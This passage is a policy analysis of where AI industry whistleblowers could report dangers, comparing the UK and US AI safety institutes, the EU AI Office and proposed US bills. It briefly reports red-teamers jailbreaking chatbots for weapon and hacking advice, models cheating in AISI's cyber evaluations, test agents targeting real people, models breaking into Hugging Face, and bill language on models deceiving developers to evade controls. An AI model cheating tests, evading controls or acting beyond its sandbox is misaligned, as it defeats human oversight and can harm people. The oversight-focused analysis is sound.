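Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office pay awards, accept anonymous reports, protect its computer systems and have enough staff to sort the reports it receives. They also want a ban on retaliation, large penalties for offenders, witness protection for people who face threats of violence, and efforts to make the office known and trusted. Their most original suggestion is an advice service for insiders who are distressed or unsure whether they have grounds to report. Stress is common among whistleblowers.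 In *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010), half of the 26 people interviewed had stress-related health problems, including panic attacks and insomnia.

The sample cannot show which kind of recipient works best, because Beri and Baker deliberately studied what attracts reports, not how an office should process them. They also acknowledge that the sample contains only successes, and they count Markopolos as one even though his warnings did not stop Madoff.

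### Why the evidence is weak

The three fields offer only a handful of authorities to compare, and these differ in many ways. The NRC has technical staff, resident inspectors, coordinators and deadlines, so nobody can tell which of these accounts for its successes.

The record probably makes these authorities look worse than they are, because the detailed case histories come mostly from scandals. Investigators reconstructed what went wrong in the Madoff and Ranbaxy cases, but few people write about a report that led to a problem being fixed quietly. The NRC leaves insiders' allegations out of its inspection reports.

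A larger gap is that published figures omit dangers nobody reported. An authority that receives 100 reports and confirms 20 would publish the same figures whether insiders left 5 or 500 other dangers unreported.

The cases suggest that a recipient should check claims itself and make someone responsible for every report, because several authorities failed to do these things. The cases cannot show how much difference either practice makes.

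### What does not carry over to AI?

There are few frontier developers, so an AI authority would probably receive few reports. In 2024 the NRC received a median of three allegations from workers at each operating reactor site. If workers at five developers made reports at that rate, the authority would get 15 a year. An expert could read each one on the day it arrived, without the sorting system that the SEC needs for 27,000 tips. But staff would get little practice, and a breakdown of reports by company could help managers guess who had made them. Beri and Baker add that AI researchers form a small, close-knit community, which could make the social consequences of reporting a colleague's work especially severe.

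AI also has few binding safety rules. An inspector can compare a reactor with its licence or a factory's records with its test results, but no rule clearly forbids what the managers in the test case did. A recipient that, like the SEC, could investigate only breaches would have to drop the case. The NRC's broader standard, which covers any "inadequacy", would suit AI better, though the recipient would then have to decide what counts as adequate.

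Awards would be hard to fund because they depend on penalties, and regulators cannot collect many where there are few rules to break. Even the SEC's fund relies on past penalties. According to the SEC, in the 2025 fiscal year the fund paid whistleblowers about $170 million and earned about $16 million in interest, but received no net deposits. A new AI authority would have no such reserve. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI insiders more than the SEC's 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, unless the penalties are very large, because many insiders would be giving up lucrative careers. At 30 per cent, an authority would have to collect almost $6.7 million in penalties to replace the nearly $2 million in shares that Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI.

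Finally, harm from AI may be faster and harder to undo. Wrongdoing had typically lasted about three years in the 19 cases where Beri and Baker could date its end. A regulator that spends six months on a fraud of that length can still stop much of it and recover some of the money. The AI tester has only ten days, and an ordinary interruption could use them up. When a government shutdown closed the SEC, *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown* told people with urgent tips to use only the agency's electronic portal. An American AI authority would need experts who keep working through a shutdown and have the power to hold a release while they check the tester's results.

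## Should an AI safety institute receive the reports?

The AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States already employ people who could check the AI tester's results in days, but the institutes cannot order a company to change or delay a model.

### The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI

The British government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is a research organisation inside a ministry, and no Act of Parliament defines its job, so ministers could change that job without new legislation. The institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

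The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release, but only because companies let it. The British government has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere that commit them to work with AISI, and Google DeepMind shares data with it under a research partnership.

The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that the government announced CAISI would run unclassified tests of "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The announcement did not mention loss of control, so an insider with evidence of a model escaping its developer might be less likely to get a hearing than the tester in the test case.

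The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put CAISI's 2026 budget at about $10 million. AISI receives about $88 million a year at the exchange rate the newspaper used.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists five companies that have agreed to let CAISI test models before release: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A presidential order of June 2026 invites companies to give the government early access but does not require it. That month OpenAI published a blueprint asking Congress to make CAISI permanent, with clear legal authority and access to classified computers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines the blueprint clause by clause and agrees that proper testing requires such computers, but expects providing them to be a substantial project.

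AISI works closely with British security agencies, but GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that slow security clearances can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions. AISI's own security also failed in July 2026, when AI agents in one of its tests targeted real people and organisations over several days before staff noticed, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026).

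### Would the law protect someone who went to an institute?

Neither government created its institute to hear from insiders. AISI describes its work as testing models, informing policymakers and doing research. It is probably not a prescribed person, since its announcements up to late October 2026, listed on the AI Security Institute blog, don't mention ministers giving it that status or any channel for insiders. When the Security Industry Authority became a prescribed person, it told workers, because people won't report through a channel they don't know about.

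A British tester might still have some protection. The Employment Rights Act also covers disclosures to recipients who are not on the list, if the worker acts reasonably and meets the other conditions. The tester in the test case has already told managers, which meets one of them. Tribunals must also consider who received the disclosure, and would probably view a confidential report to a government laboratory more favourably than a social media post. But the tester would find out whether the report was protected only after losing a job and bringing a claim. Ministers could remove this doubt by adding AISI to the list.

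California's SB 53 protects safety staff at frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger to federal authorities or certain other recipients. CAISI belongs to a federal department, so a report to it should qualify. Insiders in other states would have to rely on general state laws or on federal laws written for other purposes. KKC's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by a law firm that represents whistleblowers, argues that OpenAI's insiders have no explicit federal protection. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that AI employees can use the Dodd-Frank Act when their company breaks securities law. But that Act protects people who report to the SEC, so a report to CAISI alone would not qualify.

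The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill pending in Congress, would protect reports to Congress or a regulator, according to *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) by AIWI, a group that supports AI insiders. CAISI does not regulate anyone, so a developer could argue that the act would not protect reports to CAISI. Congress could settle the point by naming CAISI in the bill.

Some insiders may hesitate even then. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) notes that a large share of AI workers in the US are not citizens, and that employers can retaliate through visa sponsorship. These workers could lose their right to live in the country along with their jobs, and courts do not always act quickly enough to prevent this.

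### Why an institute could judge the report well

AISI's staff already do the kind of work that the tester's report would require. When The New York Times visited in May 2026, four of the institute's experts were trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce a biological weapon. It refused at first, but they then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced detailed instructions. The team had also recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips.

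The tester and the managers disagree about whether the company's filters will stop a determined user. A team like this could probably settle that within days, but it would need longer to find out whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory.

AISI may also already have access to the model. Companies sometimes let it test versions with safety filters switched off, so its staff can measure what a model can do and then check separately whether the filters hide those abilities. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, though testing may have begun before the announcement.

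Governments also know things that private testers do not. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK institute's founding paper, argued that only governments can run tests on national security questions, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, a specialist who knows which steps in making a weapon are hard can tell whether a model has explained one of them or only repeated a textbook.

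Routine testing would also help to hide the insider's identity. Like the NRC's resident inspectors on their normal rounds, an institute already testing a model could add some questions about pathogens without telling the company why.

An institute would gain a lot from such reports. AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train their best models, according to The New York Times. LawAI describes the American government's other ways of getting information from AI companies as "almost nonexistent". Tests can also mislead the people who run them. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. An insider who had seen a company's own results could tell an institute where its tests are likely to go wrong.

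### Would companies still let an institute test their models?

The institutes' main weakness is that they depend on companies' consent. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider AISI highly effective but write that its way of working has been under threat.

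The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, identifies ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including the lack of powers to demand access to models or halt their release, and insufficient protection for whistleblowers. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ. AISI would face such a disagreement if it agreed with the tester.

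Britain's access to American models also depends on the US government. On 12 June 2026, according to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. AISI was testing Mythos 5 in late July, so the directive did not shut it out for long, if at all. But the US government could issue another directive, and a British recipient might then have to judge a report about a model its staff could not use.

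Taking employees' reports could make developers less cooperative with AISI. A developer that gives AISI access to a model now gets expert testing and a chance to fix weaknesses quietly. If AISI also took reports from that developer's employees, the company's lawyers would ask how AISI might use each document and conversation. They might advise the company to share less, or to hand over models only a few days before release. Engineers who now discuss problems freely with AISI's researchers might need a manager's permission first. AISI would then know less about every model, including those nobody had complained about.

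There is some evidence against the prediction that companies would withdraw from testing if AISI received these reports. By May 2026 AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, yet Anthropic and OpenAI still let it test new models that summer with safety filters switched off. A company that withdrew would also have to explain its decision to ministers. However, the companies had agreed to those tests. A memo in which managers overrule their own safety tester could damage a company much more than the test findings did, especially in court, so its lawyers might be less tolerant of an institute that collected such memos.

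A legal right to test models would weaken the objection considerably. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause, AISI could keep testing a company's models after the company stopped cooperating, provided ministers chose to use the power.

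### Ministers, former colleagues and the institute's own tests

An AI safety institute inside government might find it awkward to accuse a company that ministers hope will invest. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament, Britain's AI minister discussed recent advances and incidents, but also said that AI could drive economic growth and that Britain should develop and benefit from the most advanced systems.

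AISI's leaders have nevertheless given ministers unwelcome advice. In November 2026, its two directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs and promised to publish it. This is good evidence that AISI can speak frankly about the technology, but telling ministers that a particular company was about to release a dangerous product would take more courage.

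Another difficulty is that the field is small. The institutes need people who have worked at the developers, so an insider may worry that the person reading a report used to work with the managers it criticises. To avoid a conflict of interest, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs another committee of MPs, asked how Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister on AI, could take a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing a public research agency. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), did not concern AISI, but it shows how easily people move between government and the companies.

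AISI could also repeat the NRC's mistake at Millstone if the staff who tested a model and saw no serious problem then checked an insider's warning about it. A different team should check the warning.

### Has anyone proposed this?

Several proposals to strengthen the institutes mostly concern testing and regulation, with little about how an institute would handle an insider's report. In 2025 ControlAI, a British campaign group, proposed turning AISI into an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. This would give AISI the power to act on a report, but it would also end the arrangement in which companies show AISI their problems because it cannot punish them.

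An earlier British plan was more modest. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described reports that the government intended to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The change in status would have made AISI more independent. In November 2026, however, MPs still described AISI as relying on voluntary cooperation. Britain has no obvious alternative, since the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates AI regulation.

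OpenAI's blueprint would protect employees who report severe risks to "company leadership, regulators, or other appropriate authorities", but it does not specify whether these include CAISI. CAISI would have to test the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

Khan objects that this kind of test does not really control releases, and that it would bind companies least when CAISI was busiest. An insider's warning would add to CAISI's work in the last days before the deadline, and any delay would favour the company. Khan also notes that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", so an employee could not be sure which reports the law protected.

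Burnham has suggested something closer to the NRC's resident inspectors. In a transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. A worried tester could easily reach an expert on site, although colleagues might notice the visit. Burnham did not say whether these experts would work for AISI or whether they would take complaints.

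### The test case at an institute

Suppose the tester contacts AISI ten days before the release, and AISI already has the model. A specialist in biological weapons could read the test records that day, and other staff could spend the next few days trying to get past the filters. If the filters held, people with no stake in the release would tell the tester that the managers were probably right.

If the filters failed, AISI would normally tell the company, which might repair them. AISI would first have to make sure its message did not identify the tester, perhaps by describing only its own results. If the managers still refused to delay the release, AISI could warn ministers and security agencies, but the model would be released anyway unless the company changed its mind. Publishing the results would pressure the company but might also help people who wanted to misuse the model.

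The case becomes much harder if AISI does not have the model, because it would have to ask the company for it. A sudden request about biological weapons ten days before a release could identify the person managers had just overruled as the source of the report. CAISI would face the same problems with far less money.

| Test | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reach | Uncertain: probably not a prescribed person | Probably good for safety staff in California, uncertain elsewhere |
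| Technical competence | Strong | Good, but with a much smaller budget |
| Secure receipt | Partial: close to security agencies, but has announced no channel for insiders | Partial: no law sets up a channel for insiders |
| Power to act | Persuasion only | Persuasion only |
| Speed | Days if it has the model, otherwise up to the company | The same, if staff are free |
| Independence | Partial: inside a ministry and reliant on developers | Partial: the same |
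| Duty to answer | None, unless ministers make it a prescribed person | None in law |

Some of these weaknesses are easy to fix. Ministers could make AISI a prescribed person, which would clarify the tester's protection and normally require AISI to publish yearly figures. AISI could also open a secure inbox and promise to acknowledge reports within a day, but none of these changes would let it stop a release.

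### Could an institute assess reports for another body?

An institute could instead judge the evidence on behalf of a body that has the power to act. The insider would report to that body, which would remove the insider's name and any other identifying details. It would then ask the institute a technical question, such as whether a user could get past a model's filters. The institute would answer within a few days, and the other body would decide whether to delay the release.

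This would reduce the conflict over access, because the institute would not handle complaints or know who had made them. It would also fit AISI's existing work. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI's findings already inform the government's dealings with companies and national security partners. Companies might still guess that an unusual test followed a complaint, so the institute would need to run enough unscheduled tests that a test prompted by a complaint would not stand out.

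Passing the report between two bodies takes time and creates another chance of failure, but a rough calculation suggests that this may be worth it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the insider comes forward, a 95 per cent chance that the institute judges the evidence correctly, and an 80 per cent chance that everyone acts in time. Suppose also that the transfer between the two bodies works 90 per cent of the time, and that the second body has enough authority in 60 per cent of cases. As in the first section, the figures are invented. The chance of success is

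0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

An institute acting alone avoids the transfer but needs companies to follow its advice. If they did so 10 per cent of the time, the chance of success would be about 0.06. To match the two bodies together, the institute would need companies to follow its advice at least 54 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.6). Companies might do that when a repair is cheap, but they are less likely to when managers have already considered the danger and decided to go ahead.

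This arrangement could fail as it did at the FDA over Vioxx, where David Graham's office had findings about the drug but could not make the office that had approved it act on them. A body that receives an institute's assessment should therefore have to record its reasons for rejecting any findings, and the institute should be able to take a serious disagreement to someone more senior.

The institute would also need the model itself. If the company had not supplied it, the body with legal powers would have to demand it for the institute and delay the release until the tests were finished.

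## Should a regulator with powers over AI receive the reports?

Unlike AI safety institutes, a regulator can have the power to demand a model from its developer and to stop the model's release. The European AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has both powers and already takes reports from insiders. The United States has no such federal body, but members of Congress have drafted several bills that would create one in the Commerce Department.

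### The AI Office's inbox

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission, people may use it if they have a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots) or certain other AI systems that the Office supervises. According to eucrim, these people include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can report suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language and attach documents.

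Insiders do not have to give their names. The tool gives each of them a secure inbox where they can follow their report's progress and answer the Office's questions anonymously. Dinesh Thakur's first emails about Ranbaxy, sent under a false name, got no reply from any regulator. An inbox like this would have let officials test his claims by asking him for a document or a date. The Office also encrypts reports and restricts which of its staff can read them.

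The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, to tell the insider within 14 working days whether the matter is within its powers, and to report on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The 14-day answer is a useful addition to the deadlines in the EU's Whistleblower Directive. Most outside reports to the European Medicines Agency turn out to be another body's responsibility, and an insider reporting a dangerous model cannot wait months to learn that.

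The Commission's page on the tool does not give the number of reports received. A low number would not prove that the tool had failed, because the European Medicines Agency gets only a few dozen a year from a much larger industry.

A second form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, is open to everybody but is a poor substitute. It requires complainants to identify themselves, and it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which set out the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. Businesses that build products on another company's model have a separate channel for those complaints. A university researcher who thinks a frontier model is unsafe therefore has no obvious form to use, so reports from insiders matter more to the Office.

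### What changed on 2 August 2026

Until 2 August 2026, the Whistleblower Directive covered reports to the AI Office only if they also concerned a subject such as product safety or privacy. It now covers any report of a breach of the AI Act. If a company dismisses someone who has made such a report, the company must prove it had another reason. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, and may report a breach that has not happened yet but very probably will. A tester can therefore go to the Office before a release and remain protected even if the concern turns out to be mistaken.

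The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on the same day, and it exercises them through the AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

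The AI Act also imposes a duty that an insider can accuse a company of breaching. Companies that make the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which, according to the Act's preamble, include making weapons easier to develop. If the tester in the test case has evidence that the company's filters fail, the tester can reasonably argue that the company has not done enough to reduce this risk. An insider has no argument as direct under American law.

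The procedure is slow, however. The Office must consult a board of national representatives before it tests a model itself, and it can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only if the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission must present its preliminary findings and let the company reply before fining it. Companies do not need the Office's approval to release a model, so the model normally goes on sale during this process.

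The Commission's power is also limited to the European market. It could keep a model from European customers, but the company could still sell it elsewhere, and a user in another country who got its help with a weapon could still harm Europeans. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market, so it may not reach a model that a company uses only inside its laboratories in California. Such a model can still cause harm outside the company, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing.

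### Is an employee in California protected?

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that most of the relevant employees of frontier developers live in California (Bullock, 2026). They may use the AI Office's tool, because eligibility depends on their connection to the company, and the AI Act binds foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. But they probably have little protection if they do.

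The Whistleblower Directive works through the laws and courts of the member states. An Irish court can help an American company's employee in Dublin, but it has little power over a contract between a Californian company and a Californian employee, even though the Directive does not expressly exclude people who work outside the EU.

California's SB 53 protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to a foreign regulator. The state's general whistleblower statute covers breaches of American law, so a breach of the AI Act would qualify only if it also broke a rule in the United States.

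The employee may also face a lawsuit for disclosing secrets. US federal law gives immunity to people who confidentially reveal a trade secret to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, in order to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not mention foreign officials. After the export controls that the US government imposed on Anthropic's models in June 2026, sending a foreign authority detailed evidence of what a model can do might cause further legal trouble.

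An insider in California therefore depends on the anonymous inbox, much as Europeans did before August 2026. The information could still be valuable, because once the Office knows which documents exist, it can demand them from the company. But a careful lawyer would tell the insider to speak to an American authority first, and perhaps to no one else.

### The proposals in Congress

The first detailed proposal was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would turn CAISI, the American testing institute, into something close to a regulator. CAISI would get $100 million a year, about ten times its 2026 budget, to write rules for companies and license their auditors. Companies would have to report serious safety incidents to it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent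 danger. Members of the public could report incidents too, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

The draft would forbid AI companies from punishing employees for reporting violations of federal AI law. Bullock argues that this adds little because state laws, including California's, already protect such reports. Bullock also argues that the draft omits the more important case of a serious danger that breaks no law. It would not protect the tester in the test case. Unlike the California and Illinois laws, the draft does not require developers to tell employees about their rights or give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Trahan's office indicated that it might strengthen the whistleblower section.

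Instead, Obernolte and Trahan left whistleblower protection out. On 23 July 2026 they introduced the draft's provisions on frontier developers as the FRONTIER Act, numbered H.R. 9925 according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's nine sections, none of which protects whistleblowers. Policy groups still praised the bill. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They’re Saying*, a collection of endorsements published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

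Three newer proposals had appeared by early December 2026. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte's formal support. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

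Their comparison does not mention whistleblowers. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act did not mention them either when they announced its outline in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), though they promised incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers. The bills may contain protections for insiders that these summaries omit, but nobody is presenting such protection as a main purpose of the bills.

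| Proposal | Regulator | Insiders protected | Power over a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | CAISI, with new powers | Employees who report breaches of federal AI law | Fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules, but no clear power to make a company improve weak safeguards |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | None | Secretary of Commerce may suspend a model for 45 or 90 days |
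| FRONTIER Act (revised) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | None mentioned by Hashim and colleagues | Government may block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, December 2026) | Commerce Department, with evaluators inside companies | None mentioned by Hashim and colleagues | Secretary may block a release; models must meet government standards |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | None mentioned by Hashim and colleagues | No release without approval |

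The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect insiders, but it is separate from legislation to create a regulator, so Congress could pass either without the other. Campaigners have worried about both outcomes. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups demanded binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits as a minimum, and listed whistleblower protections among other measures that deserved attention. Transparency International U.S. (2025) opposed any deal that overrode state AI laws in exchange for federal whistleblower protection. It argued that whistleblowers would trust the system less if the conduct they reported no longer broke any law and nobody could act against it.

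### An insider's report under the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how a regulator can have strong powers and still be a bad recipient. Section 4 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the new Under Secretary 180 days to set up a confidential channel for reports of "critical safety incidents", open to developers and to any member of the public. An employee could use it. But the bill limits these incidents to four kinds:

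- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The tester's discovery is none of these, because the model did what a user asked and nobody has been hurt yet. The bill provides a second channel for reporting catastrophic risks that have not yet caused harm, but only large frontier developers may use it. This excludes the tester but lets the managers who overruled the tester send the government their own account.

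The Under Secretary "shall" review every report from a developer but only "may" review one from the public, so the Under Secretary could legally leave an employee's warning unread, as happened with the complaint about Abbott's infant formula. The bill lets only officials who need the reports see them, but state attorneys general could choose to receive copies. Those copies would make it more likely that an insider's report reaches someone who cares, but also that the company learns who wrote it.

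An insider might do better to talk to an independent verification organisation. These are private bodies, licensed by the government, which the very largest developers would have to hire to check how they manage catastrophic risks. They would have a right to see unredacted records and speak to staff, and would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if they concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A tester could raise the problem in an interview the company had arranged, which would attract less attention than a report to the federal government.

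However, the developer would choose and pay this organisation. Bullock warns that auditors under a similar arrangement in Illinois would compete to give their customers the least trouble. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules and by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an organisation's licence in certain cases, such as when it fails to spot models with inadequate safeguards. But the bill would not stop the developer from dismissing an employee for being frank with the auditor. Congress could fix much of this by opening the second channel to insiders, requiring someone to read what they send, and forbidding retaliation.

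### Why the power to stop a release matters

The US government has shown that it can take a model off the market without an AI regulator. According to Bullock, the export controls of June 2026 in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public altogether. He writes that the government seemed caught by surprise, relied on legal powers designed for other purposes, and gave the company no fair process. An official who received an insider's warning today would also have to improvise.

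The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers are much better suited to such a warning. The Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary assessment, without the usual notice to the company if the danger was too imminent. The order would last up to 45 days and could cover a model that the company used only internally, which the EU's powers may not reach. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations could carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

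A 45-day hold would give specialists time to attack the filters, and perhaps to find out whether the model's advice works in a laboratory. If the tester was wrong, the company would lose six weeks, a serious but recoverable setback.

The case for a regulator rests mainly on this power. A regulator can also demand evidence, which helps because an insider should not have to copy a company's secret files to be believed. A tester could tell the AI Office that the managers' written decision exists and leave the Office to demand it. Officials should ask for every safety decision about the model, because asking only for the one the tester disputes could expose the tester.

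### Who would control the regulator?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would personally decide whether to issue an emergency order and would appoint the Under Secretary who receives the reports. The Great American AI Act would also have had the Secretary appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). One politician could therefore decide what happened to every insider's warning. In July 2026, Bullock wrote that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, and that his public views had not changed even after Cabinet colleagues began to take those concerns more seriously.

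One clause in the July bill worsens this problem by making an emergency order the only way anyone in the federal government could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause would protect companies from improvised orders like the one in June, which is a reasonable aim, but it would also mean that no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds if the Secretary ignored a warning. Congress would receive a copy of each order, but the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no duty to tell Congress when the Secretary refuses to issue one. Requiring written reasons for a refusal would help, because inspectors or legislators could later find out who had seen the warning.

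Bullock answers that Congress should build the legal structure anyway, because a later Secretary, or the same one after a serious incident, may be willing to use it. That is a good reason to pass a law, but it is less reassuring to an insider with a warning now.

The AI Office is also close to politicians, because it is part of the Commission, which handles the EU's trade relations and wants more investment in AI. Restricting an American company's newest model could start a dispute with the US government. Even if the Office's staff judge the evidence fairly, their superiors may want to wait before acting.

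Companies can weaken a regulator by lobbying over the law that creates it. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. This is one journalist's reading, and companies in every industry lobby over the laws that will bind them. But whatever body the final law created would receive insiders' reports about these same companies.

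A regulator that approves models also gains an interest in defending its approvals, as the FDA did with Vioxx. This is a particular risk under the MONITOR Act because the Act would require approval before every release.

### How long would it take to start?

The AI Act became law in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until two years later. An American regulator might take nearly as long. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for verification organisations, and the largest developers would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire one. Insiders might wait 18 months or more for an auditor to talk to. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take 18 months to start, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem.

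Supporters of early legislation cite the same facts as reasons to act quickly. Bullock points out that a government cannot build technical expertise within days or months of discovering the need for it. Khan suggests that government testers could be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers. This argument favours the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside companies, over the other two bills, which rely on private organisations.

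The SAFE AI Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders almost immediately, while the rest of the system is being built. This timing is sensible because CAISI already employs people who could assess an urgent report. If Congress opened a channel for insiders on the day the emergency powers took effect, they would have somewhere to report long before the regulator was complete.

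### The test case in Brussels and Washington

Suppose the tester works in Dublin and reports to the AI Office on a Monday, ten days before the model goes on sale. The Office could take until the day before the release to acknowledge the report, and until eight days after the release to say whether the matter was within its powers.

These are maximum times, and officials could move much faster. A biologist could read the test records on the first day, and the Office could demand the company's documents that week. A company that expects to deal with the Office for years might agree to a short delay. The Office could hardly complete its own formal evaluation before release, however, so it would probably have to restrict the model afterward. That would still be worth doing if the model ran on the company's computers, but it would be useless if people had already downloaded the model. The Office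 could do the same if the tester worked in San Francisco, but the tester would have much less protection.

If the July FRONTIER Act were in force, the San Francisco tester would send a report through a channel meant for incidents, and somebody would have to choose to read it. If the report persuaded that person, the Secretary could suspend the model within days. Lawyers would argue about whether the risk was imminent and whether it could plausibly lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The company would say that its filters work. Because the bill excludes publicly available help, the company would also say that the model's advice is already in textbooks. Only state law would protect the tester. The bill would block new state obligations on developers only for transparency, audits and incident reporting, so SB 53's protection for insiders would probably survive, though a court might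 have to confirm it.

| Test | AI Office | Commerce Department under the July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal reach | Good for staff in the EU who suspect a breach of the AI Act, poor for staff in the US | Poor: no ban on retaliation, and the public channel covers only incidents |
| Technical competence | Can appoint independent experts | Would have to hire staff for a new office |
| Secure receipt | Good: encrypted, anonymous inbox | Partial: access is restricted, but states may obtain copies |
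| Power to act | Strong, but only in the EU market | Strong, including over models used internally |
| Speed | Up to seven working days to acknowledge, and a slow formal procedure | Days if the Secretary is persuaded, but no deadline for reading an insider's report |
| Independence | Partial: inside the Commission | Weak: political appointees decide |
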